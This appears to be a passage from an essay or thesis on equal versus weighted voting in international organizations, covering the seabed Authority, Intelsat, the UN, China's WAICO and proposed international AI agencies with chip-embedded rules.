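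With all 36 Council members voting, it takes 13 votes to block a two-thirds majority. Under the 1994 rules, three votes in one of the small chambers are enough. The rules also guaranteed the largest economy a seat among the consumers, so the United States could have blocked a decision with two of the three other members of its chamber. Posner and Sykes call this a near-veto. The Council must decide by consensus how to share the income from mining. Posner and Sykes see some logic in this stricter rule, because a majority has most to gain from taking money and delay does less harm in sharing income than in licensing.

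Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Russia and China all joined in the next few years, which suggests that the changes mattered to industrial states. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never ratified it. Forethought attributes this to the lack of weighted voting, but Posner and Sykes, whom it relies on, find it unclear why the new rules did not satisfy the United States. They suggest that it may have feared deadlock, disliked sharing revenue, or been willing to wait for better terms because mining was not yet profitable.

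Domestic politics is a simpler explanation for the American absence. Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all supported ratification, but it requires the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. In 2012, 34 of the 100 senators declared their opposition, just enough to defeat it. The safeguards had satisfied three presidents, so the absence is poor evidence that the United States would have accepted only weighted votes.

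The chambers may also have made the Council work better. Bräuninger modelled the Council's likely decisions between 1996 and 2002 with and without the chambers, and found that the chambers made stable outcomes more likely. But stable rules are of little use to the Authority if a country with the technology mines without following them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law.

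### Leaving an organization with equal votes

Small states ask for safeguards too. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, found withdrawal clauses in 41 per cent of treaties with unanimous decisions, 57 per cent of those with equal votes and majority rule, and 77 per cent of those with weighted votes. At the IMF's founding, an adviser to the US State Department thought the right to leave would discourage large members from abusing their votes.

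In a related working paper, Daßler and colleagues describe such clauses as insurance for weak states. The pattern suggests that governments, powerful or not, want a way out whenever others can outvote them. Payton similarly argues that states consider the likely result of a vote when they bargain over consensus procedures. But a right to leave gives little protection to a government that depends on the organization.

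Powerful states can leave an organization more easily. The United States left WHO in January 2026 and is due to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. The thesis explains these departures only in part. WHO could not bind the United States to the Pandemic Agreement, and the American government had already rejected the amended health regulations. In his order to leave, Trump complained about WHO's handling of COVID-19 and the size of American payments, and did not mention equal votes.

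In the example above, a powerful state that can get 6 on its own would leave if membership were worth only 5, even if the other members could never bind it. So non-binding decisions make an organization safe to join but don't give a state enough reason to stay. UNESCO fits the thesis better, because the United States gave the admission of Palestine, a vote it had lost, as one reason for leaving.

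Daßler and colleagues believe that declining powers increasingly use vetoes and withdrawal to pressure organizations they can no longer lead. They suggest giving the most important members special privileges and penalizing them if they leave. Such a penalty would be hard to collect, as WHO has found with its unpaid American dues.

### Prestige, habit and friendly majorities

Equal votes may attract members while requiring powerful states to give up little. In the early 1960s the United States could have built a worldwide satellite network on its own, according to Forethought, but it wanted the good publicity of an international project. The result was Intelsat, founded in 1964, which weighted votes by telephone traffic and guaranteed the United States more than half. From 1973 Intelsat also had an assembly in which every government had one vote. Votes stayed weighted on the board, which managed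 the system and made the decisions that affected the American investment. The United States kept a much larger vote there than other governments, though its share was limited to 40 per cent.

Habit also had some influence, since governments had voted equally at diplomatic conferences long before the UN existed. But it did not force them to repeat the rule. In 1944 and 1945, largely the same governments designed the IMF with weighted votes and the General Assembly with equal ones. In disputes over voting rules, each side prefers the principle that gives it more votes. O'Neill and Peleg (2000) observe in *Reconciling Power and Equality* that rich states usually point to their financial contributions and poor states to sovereign equality.

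The United States may have accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly in 1945 because it expected to win most votes, as it usually did until decolonization. Demands for weighted votes grew afterwards. Manno (1966) proposed them for selected Assembly decisions, and Congress later wanted them for the budget. Expected majorities help explain why American governments at first worried little about equal votes on the budget, but not why the great powers also insisted on a Security Council veto and an Assembly that could mostly only make recommendations.

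Powerful states can also influence an organization in ways other than voting. *Limits of Expertise* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) models how governments and officials behave. In the model, a secretariat with more expertise distorts its recommendations less, so a larger share of the votes is worth less to the dominant state. This could help explain why powerful states accept equal votes in technical bodies such as ICAO, but the result is theoretical, and ICAO's safeguards offer another explanation.

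### Whether equal votes are fair

The strongest moral argument for equal votes is based on the idea that states represent their peoples. Besson and Martí argue that each people should have an equal say in international law, and that none should be able to impose its views on the others or have significantly more political power. If votes were proportional to population, a few large states could outvote most of the UN's members on every question.

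There is some evidence that weighted votes let powerful states favour certain partners. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) compares institutions where larger contributions bring more votes with more equal ones such as the UN. In the first group, large economies can steer resources towards preferred partners. The study found no sign of this favouritism in the more equal institutions, where richer countries also paid proportionally more. But a development bank and the UN do different work, so voting rules may not explain the whole difference.

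Posner (2006), in *International Law*, replies that one vote for each state is not democratic, because some states are huge and others tiny, and that democracy between states would require votes based on population. Besson and Martí can answer that equality between peoples is a different principle from equality between individuals. That answer gives Tuvalu a good claim not to be ruled by India, but it is less convincing as a reason to count Tuvalu's vote as much as India's on a rule for India.

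Many governments do not represent their people well. Besson and Martí accept this, and would let cities, regions and private organizations take part alongside states. Weighting votes by population would not solve this problem, because an unelected government of a large country would then cast far more votes on behalf of people who had not chosen it.

Critics also complain that equal votes separate decisions from responsibility, since the UN members that pay least can pass its budget without the rest. Defenders can point out that rich taxpayers do not get extra votes in national elections. A state that pays little can also have a large stake in a decision. An island state pays little towards an agreement on shipping emissions, but it may lose land if the agreement fails. This justifies giving the island a say but does not ensure that the states with the ships will carry out what it votes for.

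Richard Hudson, an American peace campaigner, tried to meet both complaints with a proposal called the "binding triad". According to The Foreign Service Journal (2006), a General Assembly resolution would become binding if its supporters made up a majority of states, represented a majority of the world's people and paid a majority of contributions. This would prevent small states from passing binding resolutions by numbers alone, while still requiring large states to win the support of a majority of states.

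At current budget rates, the United States and China could block a binding resolution with any partners that paid another 8 per cent of the budget, such as Japan and Germany. Hudson's proposal would give the two countries much better protection than they have in the Assembly now. But it would also let the Assembly make law for them, and it requires a Charter amendment that both countries would have to ratify before it could take effect.

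## Equal voting in existing and proposed AI bodies

Governments creating a new organization can choose its voting rule without amending the UN Charter. WAICO, the AI organization that China proposed and will host in Shanghai, gives every member one vote. China's vote will count as much as that of Dominica, a Caribbean island state with about 70,000 people. The United States has not signed the founding agreement, and The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* reports that no EU member or other G7 country has joined. Of the two main builders of frontier AI, WAICO's members can therefore outvote only China.

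### How WAICO decides

WAICO has only two permanent organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Every member sits on the Council, so it is in effect an assembly, and no smaller organ with reserved seats stands above it. According to an article-by-article analysis of the agreement by Konstantinos Magliveras, a Greek professor of international law, the Council can decide only when two-thirds of all members attend, and it must first try for consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. A member could delay a vote by asking for more talks, unless the Council's rules of procedure limit how long those efforts may last.

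Twenty-nine governments signed the agreement in July 2026, and by 12 August China's foreign minister put the number at 38. The table also includes a membership of three, which is enough for WAICO to start work.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if all members vote | Votes that block if all members vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
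| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras writes that, with 29 members, 13 votes would be enough at a meeting of 20, but 13 is only 65 per cent of 20. At a poorly attended meeting, 18 governments could decide for all 38 members, or fewer if some of those present abstained and the Council did not count abstentions.

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first member to ratify and that preparations to set up the organization were continuing, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. The Russian state news site Vesti reports that Russia's government then accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of who has joined. Acceptance normally has the same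 legal effect as ratification, so Russia would be the second of the three.

It is unclear whether WAICO has a third. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement enters into force on 26 November. But it gives the same date for the Russian decree and names no third country, so 26 November may be the date of the decree alone.

The first few members could have unusual influence, because the agreement leaves many details to the Council's rules of procedure and financial regulations, which those members might write. With three members, two make a quorum, and Magliveras points out that a single vote in favour could then carry a decision, presumably because the other member abstains. Governments that joined later could change the rules, but if that also took a two-thirds majority, 13 of 38 members could keep a rule that one or two governments had adopted. The problem would disappear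 if most signatories ratified before the Council first met, or if the first members agreed to leave the important choices until the others joined.

### Contributions and withdrawal

WAICO will base its members' annual dues on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union. The union has ten classes and an additional one for the least developed countries. Each member in the top class pays 50 units and a least developed country pays half a unit, a ratio of 100 to 1. In the UN's regular budget, the United States pays 22,000 times as much as a state on the minimum rate.

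If China paid 50 units and the other 37 members paid 3 each on average, China's share of the dues would be

50 / (50 + 37 × 3) ≈ 31 per cent.

The actual share could be quite different, because the Council may also consider development and ability to pay. The Council will set the scale of contributions, so the members that pay least will have the same vote on it as China.

But dues may not be the main source of money. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects and, with the Council's approval, accept contributions from other organizations, companies and individuals. Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, notes in the newspaper Kommersant that the agreement does not cap any one donor's share or require a public register of what WAICO receives. A donor that paid for most of WAICO's programmes could have much more influence than its share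 of the dues suggests, as the United States did at WHO.

A member can leave WAICO by giving at least a year's written notice, but it still owes any unpaid dues. The right to leave protects China from decisions it dislikes once the year is over. Dominica has the same protection but would find it harder to replace what it gets from membership.

### Could the members outvote China?

The other members could legally outvote China. China has no veto, and with all 38 members voting it would need 12 others to block a decision. For example, China could not keep the United States out on its own, since any state may apply and the Council approves new members.

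China would probably find 12 partners easily. It has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and promised 30 countries a system that warns of dangerous weather. Governments that want these things have a reason to avoid embarrassing China in the Council. WAICO may also give China a "standing constituency for its UN positions", Veronika Blablová writes in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute of Asian studies. If so, its partners' votes would help China most outside WAICO, in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is much harder to gather.

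Some members have other options. Brazil and Indonesia are large countries with many trading partners. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips and AI supply chains, in June 2026 and then signed the WAICO agreement in July. According to Sytnik, American officials have drafted a warning that countries joining a competing Chinese system could lose their place in the coalition. If Washington issued the warning, Kazakhstan's choices in WAICO would depend on its relations with Washington as well as Beijing.

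SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a report from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure looks high, since the members have about 3.3 billion people, roughly two-fifths of the world total. China has more than 40 per cent of those people but one vote in 38, so it has given up more weight than any other member compared with voting by population.

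The effect of a vote that China lost would depend on the subject. If the Council elected a chairperson China disliked, that person would take office. If it adopted a safety standard for open models over Chinese objections, China could decline to apply it. Magliveras thinks WAICO could create binding principles and guidelines without another treaty. The functions he lists include aligning members' rules and technical standards but not ordering a government to restrict a developer, so China could argue that such an order went beyond the agreement. Members settle disputes by consultation, and the agreement does not provide for compulsory arbitration.

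A serious defeat might also lead China to give notice of withdrawal, which would leave the other members without a host. SESEC observes that most members have limited technical capabilities of their own, so those remaining could keep their two-thirds majority but have little left to coordinate.

For these reasons I expect few contested votes, at least at first, but an AI standard can reflect Chinese preferences even without a contested vote. Sytnik distinguishes between having an equal vote and having an equal part in preparing decisions. The agreement requires the Secretariat to reflect the world's regions, but it sets up no permanent independent body of scientists to check draft standards. If Chinese engineers write most of the drafts, other governments may approve them because they have nobody to write an alternative.

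Standards may also spread without a written text. Blablová suggests that members could take on Chinese norms by building their services on Chinese models and infrastructure. For example, a ministry that uses a Chinese model for school tutoring accepts the developer's choices about what the model refuses to discuss, unless the ministry has the skill to change them. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero points out that the developers of the leading Chinese models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify these models. A country with good engineers therefore has more control over such a model than over one it rents from an American company.

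Chinese influence would not necessarily make AI less safe. Studies have found that users can get some leading Chinese models to break their safety rules more easily than comparable Western ones, and Blablová argues that WAICO could help if it encouraged stricter testing. Members that already use these models could benefit more from a modest testing standard that China accepts than from a strict one that it ignores.

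India's absence from WAICO is a better sign of doubt about equal votes than the United States' absence, because the United States rejects most global governance of AI. Seven of the eleven BRICS members signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. Sytnik thinks India might join if WAICO gave its members real influence over decisions. India would get one vote by joining, so that influence must come from something other than the vote.

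### Voting rules in proposed bodies

WAICO brings governments together mainly to share technology and align their policies. Researchers have proposed more powerful bodies whose voting rules range from equal votes to a veto for each of the two frontier states.

In 2018 Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an international AI agency that would help create uniform standards and inform national policy. The voting rule matters least for this kind of agency, because national governments would still have to turn its standards into law. A majority could embarrass the United States or China but could not regulate their companies.

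In 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors went further, proposing an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting minimum standards of AI oversight. Governments would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries chips. A majority that could withhold certification would therefore have real power.

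The proposal borrows features from three existing organizations that have different decision rules. ICAO's Council, enlarged from 36 to 40 seats in 2026, now needs 27 votes to adopt a standard, so it can overrule the United States and China unless 12 other members join them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them, includes both countries and decides by consensus. Under ICAO's rule, an AI organization could refuse the United States a certificate, but under the task force's rule it would need US consent to do so.

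Even under ICAO's rule, the effect of the penalty would depend on which states applied it. If the American certificate lapsed, other governments would have to keep out products built with American AI, which their own companies and hospitals might be using every day. The EU's market is large enough for such a ban to hurt the United States, but a majority made up of states with small markets would mostly harm itself.

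The draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues avoids the problem by removing the vote. The United States and China would form the leading council and decide by consensus, while other parties would follow rules they could not amend. Neither frontier state could be overruled by the other or by a majority of the parties. For everyone else, the arrangement is less equal than the UN Security Council, where the ten elected members at least have a vote.

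Researchers including James Petrie have worked on building the rules into AI chips. In one version, a chip would check its rules before running a large computation and would accept new rules only if they carried the right digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If 150 governments each held a key, designers could program the chips to accept a change signed by any 100 of those governments.

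In the other designs, a state that loses a vote still has to cooperate before the decision takes effect in its data centres. If the rules were built into chips, the state would have to cooperate only once, by installing the chips, and later decisions would take effect without its cooperation. A majority could lower the limit on training runs in an afternoon, and American and Chinese chips would stop at the new limit.

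That makes equal votes much riskier for the states that own most of the chips. A majority angry about a war or a tariff could use the same keys to disable a country's computing. The designers could limit this danger by fixing in advance which rules the chips may accept. They could also require American and Chinese signatures on every change, but that would bring back the two vetoes. Governments would also need to deal with chips already in use and check that nobody had built in a way around the rules.

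### Four votes in an agency of 150 members

In an AI agency with 150 members, all of them voting, a simple majority would be 76 votes and a two-thirds majority would be 100. If the United States and China opposed a proposal that needed two-thirds, they would need 49 allies to reach the 51 votes required to block it. If the proposal needed only a simple majority, they would need 73 allies to defeat it with a 75–75 tie.

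Suppose they find 47. The proposal then passes 101 to 49 under either rule. If two of the 101 changed sides, the vote would be 99 to 51, and anything that needed two-thirds would fail. The table shows the effect of the same 101 to 49 vote on four kinds of decision, assuming that the agency's treaty makes the last three binding.

| Decision | Majority needed | Legal result | Who must act | What the United States and China could refuse |
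|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to test frontier AI before release | Simple | No duty | Any government that wants to follow it | All of it, lawfully |
| Annual budget | Two-thirds | Every member owes its share | Each member's treasury | Payment, in breach of the treaty |
| Suspension of both countries | Two-thirds | They lose their votes and other rights of membership | The agency's secretariat | Nothing in the suspension itself, but they could stop cooperating |
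| Cap on training compute | Two-thirds | Every member must enforce the cap | Mainly the American and Chinese governments | Laws, inspections and data, in breach of the treaty |

The recommendation could still affect American and Chinese developers, because each of the 101 governments could make testing a condition for selling AI in its own country. If the 101 included the EU, India and Japan, most large developers would probably comply to keep those customers. If they were mainly small economies, a developer could leave those markets and lose little, even though the vote count would be the same.

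The agency's funding depends on how it divides its costs among members. At the UN's present contribution rates, the United States would owe $44 million of a $200 million budget and China would owe $40 million. If neither paid, the agency would have $116 million left.

The agency could protect itself with flatter dues of the kind WAICO plans. If the United States and China paid 50 units each and the other 148 members paid 3 on average, the two would provide 100 of 544 units, or about 18 per cent. If both refused to pay, the agency would then lose $37 million instead of $84 million. But poor members would owe much more. A state on the UN's minimum rate would owe about $184,000 at half a unit, compared with $2,000 under the UN's scale. Some poor members might reasonably prefer to depend on the United States and China.

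**Suspension** is the one decision the majority could carry out by itself, because the secretariat would only have to stop counting two votes. But the majority would gain very little. The two countries and their 47 allies were already two votes short of blocking a two-thirds decision. After the suspension, 148 members would remain, blocking would take 50 votes, and the 47 allies would be three short. The agency would also have alienated the governments whose territory holds about 82 per cent of recent AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

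In April 2022 the General Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Russia announced the same day that it was leaving the Council. The suspension still achieved the Assembly's aim of condemning the invasion of Ukraine, but an AI agency would need suspended countries to keep letting inspectors in.

**The cap** would create a clear legal duty and be the hardest of the four to apply. It would change nothing for most of the 101 supporters, because they have no developer near the limit. The American and Chinese governments would have to pass laws, license large training runs, keep records of chips and open their data centres to inspection. Either could refuse, and the agency would have no police to compel them. Its members could respond by withholding chipmaking equipment or closing their markets, but only a few have such equipment or a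 market large enough to matter, and the main chip factories are in Taiwan, which would probably not be a member.

Before signing, the two countries would look for ways out. If the treaty allowed members to give notice of a difference, as ICAO's does, either could lawfully ignore the cap by giving notice. If the cap needed ratification, either could decline to ratify it. Under WAICO's rule of a year's notice, a country that gave notice on the day of the vote would still be legally bound long enough to miss at least one generation of models, because developers train a frontier model in months. I doubt that either government would accept being bound even that long without a veto, unless it already wanted a cap.

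The 49 votes needed to block the cap are also easier to win than they seem. In November 2026, 57 UN members voted against the Russian draft, which was far less demanding. The United States and China could offer chips, loans or cheap models to governments with no strong view. If the two agreed, they would start with more to offer than any opposing coalition. The vote would be most dangerous to them if they disagreed, because each might then help the majority against the other.

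### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to hold talks of their own on AI. Axios reported that the American announcement also included a channel for AI incidents and called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Business Times sees the talks as a pragmatic attempt to limit a worsening technological rivalry.

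Third states have no vote in the dialogue between China and the United States, and the two participants don't vote either. Each can refuse anything the other suggests. Neither had to give up its usual position on global institutions to take part, although China tells developing countries that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. Sytnik asks whether China can keep speaking for the global South, or whether WAICO will become one more thing to bargain with in its talks with the United States.

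One practical reason to leave other states out is that if the two governments agreed to cap training compute, they could apply the cap to most of the world's frontier developers without anyone else's signature. They could also discuss verification in more detail, because proving that a data centre is obeying a limit may mean revealing how its owner built and protects it, and neither government would want to share that with 148 others. A small meeting also keeps out disputes unrelated to AI, such as Ukraine's objection to a Russian expert on the UN's scientific panel.

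The Partial Test Ban Treaty is a precedent from nuclear arms control. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished its text in July 1963, after years of wider talks had stalled, and then opened it to all states. More than a hundred joined. The three countries did most of the world's nuclear testing at the time, so the treaty quickly reduced radioactive fallout for people whose governments had taken no part in the final negotiations.

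The objection in principle is that other countries will live with the consequences. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". An AI system that caused a pandemic or disabled power grids could harm people outside the country that trained it. The two governments also share interests that other people do not. They could agree on rules that protected their own companies from new competitors and call them safety rules. If a third government had a seat, it could at least object to such rules.

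A bilateral deal would also leave gaps. France and China refused to sign the test ban and went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. About 18 per cent of recent AI compute is outside the United States and China, and that share would become more attractive to developers if both countries imposed limits. The two countries would eventually need help from the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to control the supply of chips, and states that had no part in writing the rules may demand large concessions in return for helping to enforce them.

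I think there is a stronger case for starting with two countries than for keeping the agreement to those two. Other states could have access to drafts, a right to propose changes and a share of the inspectors long before they had enough votes to bind either power. If the agreement opened to other states, it would still need an amendment rule, and the founders would probably use that rule to protect themselves.

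The parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty have equal votes on amendments, but an amendment needs a majority that includes all three original parties, so each of those three has a veto. In January 1991 the parties met to discuss extending the treaty to underground tests. They voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to keep working on the proposal. The United States and Britain, both original parties, voted against, and the treaty still allows underground tests.
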